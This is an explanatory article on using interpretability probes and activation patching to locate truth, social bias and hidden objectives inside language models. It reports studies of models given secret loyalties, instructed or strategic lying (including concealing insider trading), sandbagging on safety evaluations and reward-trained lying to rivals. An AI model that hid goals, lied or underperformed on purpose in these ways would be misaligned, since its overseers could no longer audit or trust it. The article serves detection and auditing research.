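# Locating biases and hidden misaligned objectives inside language models with interpretability probes

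## What it means to locate a bias or a goal inside a model

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The best-known probes separate true statements from false ones. Researchers also want to use probes on two harder targets, social bias and hidden objectives. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people according to their group. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour, that its developers did not intend, and that the model does not disclose when asked. Locating either one means identifying which part of the model's computation carries it.

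Watching a model's outputs without looking inside it is enough for many purposes, but it can miss misaligned goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a system with such goals could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever doing so served them. Developers also have a practical reason to look inside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that removing one capability without harming others may require knowing which components encode it.

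### Activations, directions and probes

The sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." follows a template that *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used to produce true and false statements in bulk. A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens. Within a layer, units called attention heads copy information from one token position to another, so the full stop can come to carry information about both "Chicago" and "Canada". A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately.

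Neither component replaces the list. Each adds its result to it, so every position has a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that arrives from the layer before and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A "place" in the model is therefore an address: a layer, a token position and sometimes a particular head. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer writes usually stays available to the layers after it. This is convenient for the model and a nuisance for anyone who wants to say where something is.

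An activation of 5,000 numbers is a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. If the points for true city sentences tend to lie to one side of the points for false ones, the arrow from the false group to the true group is a direction. A linear probe measures how far along such a direction an activation lies. It multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results to get a score. Barez and colleagues say the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented exceptions.

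The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor cannot use it to decide where to set the threshold for an alarm, even when it is high.

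### What a bias is and what a goal is

A single reply seldom shows bias. If a model that screens loan applications rejects one, the rejection may be correct. To test for bias, an auditor resubmits many applications with only the name changed and checks whether rejections rise for names typical of one group. The bias is a pattern across these matched inputs, and locating it means finding whatever in the model makes the decision change with the name. Finding where the model represents the applicant's group isn't enough, because a model that treats every group alike may still represent gender, for example to choose the right pronouns.

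In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers also uses lending as an example. He observes that a system may believe that lenders often refuse members of some group, or it may have such refusals as a goal, and the same concepts could be active in both cases. His starker example is the concepts *kill* and *humans*, which are present in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

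A hidden objective is even harder to tie to any one input, because it is a disposition. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a test set for methods of finding hidden behaviours, includes some models with a secret geopolitical loyalty. Such a model might favour one trade policy when a user asks about tariffs and leave a scandal out of a news summary, yet answer a cooking question like any other model. The loyalty leads to different actions in different situations, and in most situations it has no effect. Some philosophers hold that a desire is just a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, a view *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out as dispositionalism. Even researchers who reject this view can use the test it suggests, which is to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes in ways that would serve the goal.

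Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a language model that had to walk through a grid to a goal square. They rotated and mirrored the grids and swapped the start with the goal. This changed the correct moves but not the difficulty, and the model's performance showed no statistically significant change. A model that merely had a habit of moving up and to the right would have done worse. When the researchers placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Even in so small a world, this behaviour does not show whether collecting keys was a second goal or the key was just a distraction. The researchers treat the key as a distractor, but say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems.

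### Four claims about a place

A researcher who says they have found where a model represents that the Chicago sentence is false, or where it stores a bias, could be making any of four claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts about a place | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A probe can read the information from the activations there | Good scores on examples outside the training set, well above what a probe reaches on random labels |
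| Use | The model's output depends on the information there | An intervention that alters the information and shifts the output as predicted |
| Localisation | The place matters more than other places | The same intervention at comparable places, with clearly smaller effects |
| Identity | What sits there is the bias or goal itself, not a correlate | Tests in which the bias or goal and its likely correlates predict different outputs |

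The easiest claim to establish is that a probe can decode the information from the model, and even that needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. That score means little alone, since a probe can memorise its training examples, and probes extract a surprising amount even from networks with random weights. One remedy, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. A low score does not show that the information is absent either. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, a linear probe may miss structure that a nonlinear one recovers.

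Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, in which the researcher removes, swaps or adds something in the activations and observes the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a head mediates a behaviour, or a feature controls one, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something for a task only if it uses the information to perform that task.

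The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is large in practice. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting the model's activations into many small features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, but it did disturb the probe's own score. The gap also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could read hierarchical relations from all four models studied, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

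When an intervention leaves a model's output unchanged, the model may still have used the targeted information. Models often hold the same information in several places, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later components partly compensate when a researcher disables an attention head.

Localisation means comparing parts of a model, and probe scores are a poor basis for that comparison. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a clear example in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A full probe could tell two kinds of task apart at every layer, and even a much simpler probe, limited to a single direction, was informative from the first layers through layer 15. Yet intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, which the probe results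 alone gave no reason to single out.

Disabling almost any component that helps a model write fluent text will have some effect, so showing that a candidate has a larger effect than a randomly chosen component proves little. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore compares each candidate with components of the same kind in the same layer. Barez and colleagues warn that even a component whose removal greatly changes the output may perform only a fraction of the computation behind the behaviour.

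People usually care about the identity claim, and the Chicago sentence shows why the other three claims don't establish it. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on the sentence and replaced the model's activations, one place at a time, with those from a matching true sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations in three groups of places pushed the model towards answering TRUE. The first group was over the city's name, the second over the statement's last word and full stop, and the third just before the answer. All three groups have a causal effect, but the first probably encodes the city and the third encodes the answer the model is about to give, which leaves the second as the candidate for encoding truth. Marks and Tegmark proposed this as a hypothesis and tested it in the rest of the paper.

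*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example of attention heads that a task depends on but that don't hold the task's instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disabling five heads damaged arithmetic on clock times far more than other tasks, and restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If the heads held the instruction "add", moving their activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The answer to the addition prompt became more likely by 1.209 on a logarithmic scale, but activations from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the heads were carrying the general context of the prompt. Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the model and task combinations that got the full test (roughly 8 of 15), but does not rule it out for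 other components.

Locating a bias or a goal likewise requires listing its likely correlates and finding inputs that separate them. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component supposedly does, then deriving which outputs should change and which should stay the same. If a direction represents loyalty to a country, suppressing it should change the model's tariff advice and news summary, but the model should still be able to name the country's capital. If the model can no longer name the capital, the direction probably represents the country itself rather than loyalty to it.

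### Why researchers began with truth

Truth is unusually easy to probe for. Researchers can label the Chicago sentence by checking an atlas, and they can generate as many more like it as they want from a template and a list of cities. Marks and Tegmark kept to simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, so that ignorance would not affect the results. Researchers can also use logic to create tests, since inserting "not" into a statement reverses its label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation take opposite values. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the answers from this method were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own.

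No reference work supplies labels for bias the way an atlas supplies the locations of cities. The easiest label to obtain is the group that a text mentions, but a probe trained on it learns to detect the group rather than bias. To label bias itself, researchers must first decide which differences between a model's replies to matched inputs are unfair.

Goals are harder to locate than biases. A probe needs examples whose correct label the researcher already knows, and Chalmers doubts that the method extends to goals without independent information about what those goals are. Researchers commonly get around this by training a known goal into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 known behaviours, and then trained them not to disclose it. The researchers know the correct label because they chose the behaviour, but it is uncertain how closely a planted goal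 resembles one that arises by accident. The way a behaviour is planted does matter, since models that learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

### Whether, where and what

An auditor can ask whether a model has a hidden objective, where the model represents it, and what it is. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) measured "whether" and "what" separately. They trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, gave it a secret objective in its instructions, and then questioned it. Its answers were almost perfect on whether it had a secret objective, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98. The questioning recovered every detail of the objective in one task but only 28% in the worst. Neither measurement required knowing where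 in the model the objective was. *AuditBench* does not require this either, since its automated investigator submits ten guesses about a model's behaviour and succeeds if one of them is right.

Comparing a probe's scores across layers and heads gives a first, rough idea of where a model represents a bias or goal, and a reliable probe can help show whether one is present. But a probe alone can't reveal the content of an unknown goal, because it is a classifier and someone has to choose its categories before training. Belinkov lists this among the basic limits of the method. A deception probe might give the same high score to a model concealing a loyalty to a foreign government and to one concealing a habit of inventing citations. An auditor can train a probe for that loyalty, or for any other goal they suspect, but not for a goal nobody has thought of. They can still read the passages where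 a general probe scores highest and guess what the goal is. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes in this way, to generate hypotheses that then have to be checked with causal tests.

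## How a truthfulness probe is built and turned into a map

To build a truthfulness probe, a researcher collects contrasting examples, picks a token position, records the model's activations there, trains a classifier on them and scores it on held-out examples. Repeating this at every layer or attention head gives a grid of scores, usually drawn as a heat map. The bright cells show where a probe best separates true from false. The arithmetic is simple, but the researcher makes several of the choices that shape the map before doing it, including which examples and token position to use.

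### From sentences to a grid of scores

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early dataset of contrasting examples, with 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. For five of the topics, they filled in sentences from a table of facts. The true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" takes its number from hydrogen's row, and the false version takes 34 from another element's row. True and false sentences built this way share most of their words and grammar, so the probe has fewer superficial differences to learn instead of truth.

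A sentence of ten tokens produces ten activations at every layer, so the researcher has to decide which to use. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so an activation can only reflect the tokens up to its own position. The probe must therefore use an activation at or after the words that settle whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. They used the full stop instead, choosing both it and the layer (the 15th in LLaMA-2-13B) from their replacement experiment on the Chicago sentence, before fitting any probe. Other researchers score every token and average the scores, or train the probe to learn how much weight to give each token.

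The researcher runs the model over each sentence and saves the activation at the chosen position, without changing the model. The researcher then fits the probe to these activations and tests it on held-out data. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, which is a harder test than a random split of all the sentences. A probe that had only learned facts about cities would fail on sentences about animals.

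In a map of the residual stream, a high score at layer 20 may reflect information that layer 12 added. A probe on a single attention head reads only that head's output, typically 128 numbers, before it is added to the stream. This narrows the search for the information's source, although the head may just be copying something computed elsewhere in the model.

### Three ways to fit the direction

Write $x$ for an activation and $y$ for its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a probability:

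$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The list of weights $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $b$ shifts the threshold. Training looks for the values that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples.

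The difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The score of a new activation $x$ is $\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top x$. When the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected score, $\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the examples spread around the mean of their class.

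Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and four statements produced the values below. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ = (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Plain score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (3, 2) | 6 | 19 |
| True B | (−1, −2) | −2 | 7 |
| False C | (1, 3) | 2 | −17 |
| False D | (−3, −3) | −6 | −9 |

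The plain score ranks B below C, so it gets three of the four true-false pairs right, an AUROC of 0.75. Within each class, however, the two numbers rise and fall together, perhaps because both also respond to the length of the sentence. Subtracting each class's mean leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, 3) and (−2, −3), which gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 \\ 5 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\text{mm}} = \begin{pmatrix} 13 \\ -10 \end{pmatrix}$$

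The corrected probe uses the second number to remove the shared variation from the first, and it ranks all four pairs correctly. A fifth activation, at (2, 3), scores 4 on the plain probe and −4 on the corrected one.

The better classifier may not be the better candidate for the model's own truth direction. Adding (2, 0) to the average false activation turns it into the average true one. Moving along (13, −10) also lowers the second number, whose average is the same for true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds this tilted direction, given unlimited data and the same spread in both classes.

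Burns and colleagues fit their direction without labels, by a method they call contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record an activation for each version, $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and do the same for "No", because otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. Finally they fit a probe $p$, of the same form as in logistic regression, to minimise

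$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(x_i^{+}) - \big(1 - p(x_i^{-})\big)\Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^{+}),\, p(x_i^{-})\big\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalizes this. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the two versions has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

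The formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true". When testing the method, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings was more accurate. Any other property that flips between the two versions would also satisfy the formula. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that although the averaging step removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Training without labels also lowers accuracy. CCS averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression trained on the labels.

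Marks and Tegmark found that probes built with difference of means, logistic regression and CCS classified statements from new datasets about equally well on the larger LLaMA-2 models. A map of accuracies would therefore hardly distinguish them. But their directions had very different effects when the researchers added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations. With probes trained on city sentences and their negations, the difference-of-means direction moved the model 85% of the way from how it answers for false statements to how it answers for true ones, compared with 33% for logistic regression and 31% for CCS.

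### The first maps of layers and heads

Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on activations from five of the 32 layers in each of two models. The best layer was the 20th in OPT-6.7b, with an average accuracy of 71%, and the 16th in LLaMA2-7b, with 83%. The same classifier reached only 54% when given sentence representations from a different language model, BERT, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a sentence was true. When they shuffled the labels, the classifier fitted 62.5% of its training examples, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it could not simply memorise the examples.

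Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) published the first detailed map of attention heads in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with several true and false answers to get 5,918 labelled examples. They recorded the output of each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads at the last token and fitted a separate logistic regression for each head. They trained on four fifths of the examples and scored each head on the rest.

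Many heads scored close to 50%. The best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%, and the stronger heads were mostly in the early to middle layers. A single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4%, barely more than the best head. TruthfulQA has about 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question, so a probe that always predicted "false" would score about 56%, and the cells just above 50% mean little. Picking the best of 1,024 heads also inflates the top score, but with nearly 1,200 examples, luck could add only about five points.

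Li and colleagues then used the map to change the model's answers. They selected the 48 heads with the highest probe accuracy and shifted the output of each one while the model wrote:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_\ell^h\left(a_\ell^h + \alpha\, s_\ell^h\, \theta_\ell^h\right)$$

Here $a_\ell^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $Q_\ell^h$ is the fixed matrix that maps this output back into the residual stream. The formula omits the MLP. The vector $\theta_\ell^h$ points towards truthful answers for the 48 selected heads and is zero for all others. The factor $s_\ell^h$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift.

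The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model can be truthful by always declining to comment. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without the intervention. Shifting the 48 selected heads along the difference of means raised this to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's weights and 31.2% for random directions. Shifting every head, at the strength that worked best for that approach, gave only 35.4%, which suggests that selecting heads helped. No comparison used 48 heads chosen at random, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing heads by probe accuracy and how much from shifting fewer of them.

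### Narrowing instructed lying to 46 heads

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, tried to find where in a model lying happens. They kept only easy statements, which a smaller model had classified correctly with more than 85% confidence, and asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether each was true. Some system prompts told the model to be honest and others told it to lie. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie, which is so far below chance that it must have known the answers.

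Campbell and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each head's activations at the last token, using the truth of the statement as the label, and tested probes trained under one instruction on activations from the other. In the early and middle layers, many of these probes kept working, with accuracies up to 90%. After about layer 23, many fell as low as 10%, and their weights pointed in nearly the opposite direction from those of probes trained under the other instruction. Accuracy that far below chance means the probes still separate true statements from false ones but swap the labels. The researchers suggest that the lying model first computes whether the statement is true and then flips the result around layers 19 to 23.

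To test this, they used activation patching, the replacement technique from the Chicago experiment. They ran the model with the lying prompt but inserted the heads' outputs from the honest run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then patched all the heads in those layers except one, leaving out a different head each time, and found only 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy on 50 test statements. Patching only those 46, 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%, compared with 64% when they patched every head in the five layers. The researchers suspect that some of the other heads pushed the model away from the honest answer.

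Patching the same 46 heads often worked for other topics and other lying prompts. With one prompt, the patched model matched or slightly beat the honest model's accuracy on three of the six topics. With another, which simply asked for an inaccurate answer, the patched model's accuracy ranged from roughly 28% to 78%, depending on the topic and how the model's reply began.

Probing and patching gave matching results for layers but not for tokens. The probes read only the last token, yet patching the 46 heads at that token raised accuracy on the scientific facts from 4.4% to just 8.8%. Much of the relevant computation happened at earlier tokens, which this map did not cover. Campbell and colleagues call their setting a toy scenario because the model is prompted to lie and the lie is a single word. They also leave open whether the representation that flips is one of truth, of the intention to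 lie, or simply of the answer the model is about to give.

### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, studied lies told to achieve a goal. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in scenarios that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. They could not collect large numbers of such lies for training, so they trained a probe on much simpler material and tested whether it also detected these lies.

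Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on instructed pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses this design and describes it in detail. In each pair, one system prompt says that the assistant is honest and the other says that it is deceptive. In both versions, the user then asks for a fact, and the assistant's reply begins with the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply stops there, while it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe uses only activations from the reply, because the system prompt states the label. The replies are identical, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped that this difference would capture the model's intent to deceive.

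They fitted a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights ($\lambda$ = 10) at layer 22 of 80, and averaged its scores over the tokens of each response. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across their evaluation datasets, with 0.964 at the lower end for a set of role-playing scenarios that give a character a reason to lie. Even so, they called the method promising for monitoring but not yet good enough as a robust defence against deception.

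The result also depends on the model. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on pairs of the same design in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their best probe scored only 0.706 on the role-playing scenarios. They suggest that model size explains the gap from the original result. The same probe scored 0.992 on a set in which the honest and deceptive replies again had identical wording and only the context differed. The score is probably so high because that set resembles the training pairs. How well such probes generalize to other kinds of lie is a separate question.

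### Aiming the same method at a bias or a goal

Campbell and colleagues propose that methods like theirs could find where biases and misalignments exist in a model. The formulas would stay the same, but the labels, the pairs and the token positions would have to change. Bajwa and Poesio's three behaviours show how much these can vary within one model:

| Behaviour | What differs within a pair | Tokens the probe reads | Best layer for detection (of 32) | Best layers for steering |
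|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The instruction to be honest or deceptive | The start of the reply, identical in both versions | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | How much is at stake in the user's situation | Everything the user wrote | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Whether the reply endorses a false claim | The reply | 19 | 6–10 |

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

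Sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong, is the closest of the three to a social bias, because no single word determines the label. The reply "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" is sycophantic only because it is false and the user said it first. Honest agreements with users who were right made up 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, to stop the probe from learning mere agreement. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their probes could distinguish sycophantic from honest agreement, so their sycophancy scores may partly measure whether the reply echoes the user.

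For the model that screens loan applications, a researcher can get a label that tracks bias more closely than the applicant's group does by running each application twice under different names and recording whether the decision changed. The applications where it changed are the positive examples. Most of these will be borderline cases, so the negative examples must be borderline too, or the probe will learn to recognise borderline cases. The probe should also read a token that comes after both the name and the finances, because an activation over the name can't reflect an income stated later.

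A truth probe can absorb a model's bias. Azaria and Mitchell warn that if a model is biased against an ethnic group, their classifier may reflect that bias when it judges statements as true or false.

For a hidden objective, a researcher could use instructed pairs in which one system prompt gives the model a secret loyalty to a country, the other gives it none, and the replies are identical. The loyalty has to matter to the question, as it might with tariffs, because in a reply about cooking a probe could separate the two versions only by the trace of the instruction itself. Choosing which tokens to probe is harder than for a false statement. If the loyalty leads a model to leave a scandal out of a news summary, no word in the summary marks the omission, so the probe may have to read the tokens just before the summary begins or average over all of it. An instruction to be loyal also may not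 leave the same trace as a loyalty that the model acquired in training, where no prompt mentions it.

### What moves the peak of the map

The peak can move when the researcher changes only the test sentences. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written, the best layer moved from the 20th to the 28th, and they had no good explanation for the shift. More complex statements can also move the peak. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in later layers when they joined two claims with "and". Bajwa and Poesio explain the order in their own results the same way, saying that an instruction to deceive is simpler to represent than the stakes of a whole situation.

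Late layers also tend to reflect the model's upcoming output. Burns and colleagues lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before their prompts. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that generates the answer. CCS kept its accuracy on encoder activations, but its accuracy on decoder activations fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. An auditor looking for concealed information therefore has a reason to distrust a peak in probe accuracy near the output.

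Averaging over tokens can help or hurt a probe. In detecting high stakes, where the evidence is spread through the text, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression did better on new conversations when it averaged over all the tokens than when it used only the last one (0.774 against about 0.69). For sycophancy, using the last token worked best because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word.

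The map also depends on the type of probe. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) replaced the linear probe on each head with a small neural network and averaged over several final tokens. In their map of LLaMA-2-7B, information about truthfulness was spread over many more heads, and the change was largest in the first six layers. Choosing heads from the new map, and averaging over several tokens when computing the shift, raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA to 50.2%, compared with 36.4% for the original method. The linear probes may have missed heads that matter. But a more flexible probe can also combine clues that the model never combines at that point, so a brighter cell doesn't prove that the model represents truth there.

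Sometimes the scores hardly peak. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio's scores were at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. They reported layer 12 because their rule was to pick the earliest layer tied for the highest score. A different rule, or a few different sentences, could have moved the reported location several layers later.

Identifying the right layer may not locate the information a probe needs precisely enough. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing lies at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they tested it on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, the AUROC was 0.606. They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and restricted the probe to a selected few. With about 14 components, the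 AUROC rose by 0.23, so the layer already contained information that the first probe had missed. They needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose the components, and they did not test whether the model uses those components.

As in the Chameleon-7B example, the layers where a map shows the best detection may be the wrong ones for intervention. Bajwa and Poesio's probes worked best at layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy, but adding a direction in layers 6 to 10 had the most effect on the model's own judgement of a conversation.

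## What the training labels leave undecided

A map of probe scores shows where a model represents truth only if the probes measure truth. A perfect score on held-out examples shows only that the probe's output matches the labels. If a second property would produce the same labels on every example, the score is equally good evidence that the probe measures that property.

Campbell and colleagues could not tell whether the representation that flipped in their lying model encoded the truth or the answer the model was about to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game in which the two differ.

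### One probe with two names

On each trial of the game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters' meanings on every trial. In the trials below, L stands for 0 and K for 1.

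| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | The secret value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if the correct letter comes first in the alphabet, 1 if it comes second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The model's letter, turned back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

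On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted to those trials are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Auditors can easily end up with such data, because they have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has caught lying.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which ties the probe's two scores together. Let $s(x)$ be the probe's score on a trial, $x_1$ a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $x_0$ one whose true bit is 0. The AUROC for the true bit, counting ties as half, is

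$$A_{\text{truth}} = P[s(x_1) > s(x_0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}P[s(x_1) = s(x_0)]$$

For the prescribed answer, the trials with a true bit of 0 become the positive examples:

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P[s(x_0) > s(x_1)] + \tfrac{1}{2}P[s(x_1) = s(x_0)]$$

The two AUROCs add up to exactly 1 because any pair of scores in the right order for the true bit is in the wrong order for the prescribed answer, and vice versa, while a tie counts as half for each. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with a true bit of 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two with a true bit of 0. Only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5) is in the right order for the true bit, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

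A good prescribed-answer probe would produce a truth score far below 0.5, so such a score does not by itself show that the model has hidden or erased what it knows. Jayabahu cites two earlier studies with AUROCs of about 0.37 on deceptive material, one after reinforcement learning and one with prompted deception, but does not claim that aliasing explains either result.

### Adding the rival trials

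Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on held-out rival trials across three training runs. A second probe, fitted to the true bit on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations. In four other reward-trained models that lied to rivals at least 99.6% of the time, the first kind of probe scored 0.056 or less and the second scored 1.000.

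The second probe can't be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and the opposite answer for a rival. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the role can reproduce that rule, so the probe must be reading something else, such as the bit itself.

A probe trained on perfectly aliased labels can invert, but it doesn't always. Mistral-7B, trained with the same rewards, learned to give rivals one fixed value regardless of the true bit. That value was false on 53.5% of rival trials, which could be mistaken for occasional deception if the trials weren't split by the true bit. The probe fitted on Mistral-7B's ally trials scored 0.969 for truth on rival trials, even though its training labels were just as ambiguous.

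The result has two important limits. The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward, which would be weak evidence about a truth the model has to work out. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not compare the probes on training sets of equal size. The experiment shows that the bit can be recovered, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Testing whether the model uses the bit requires interventions.

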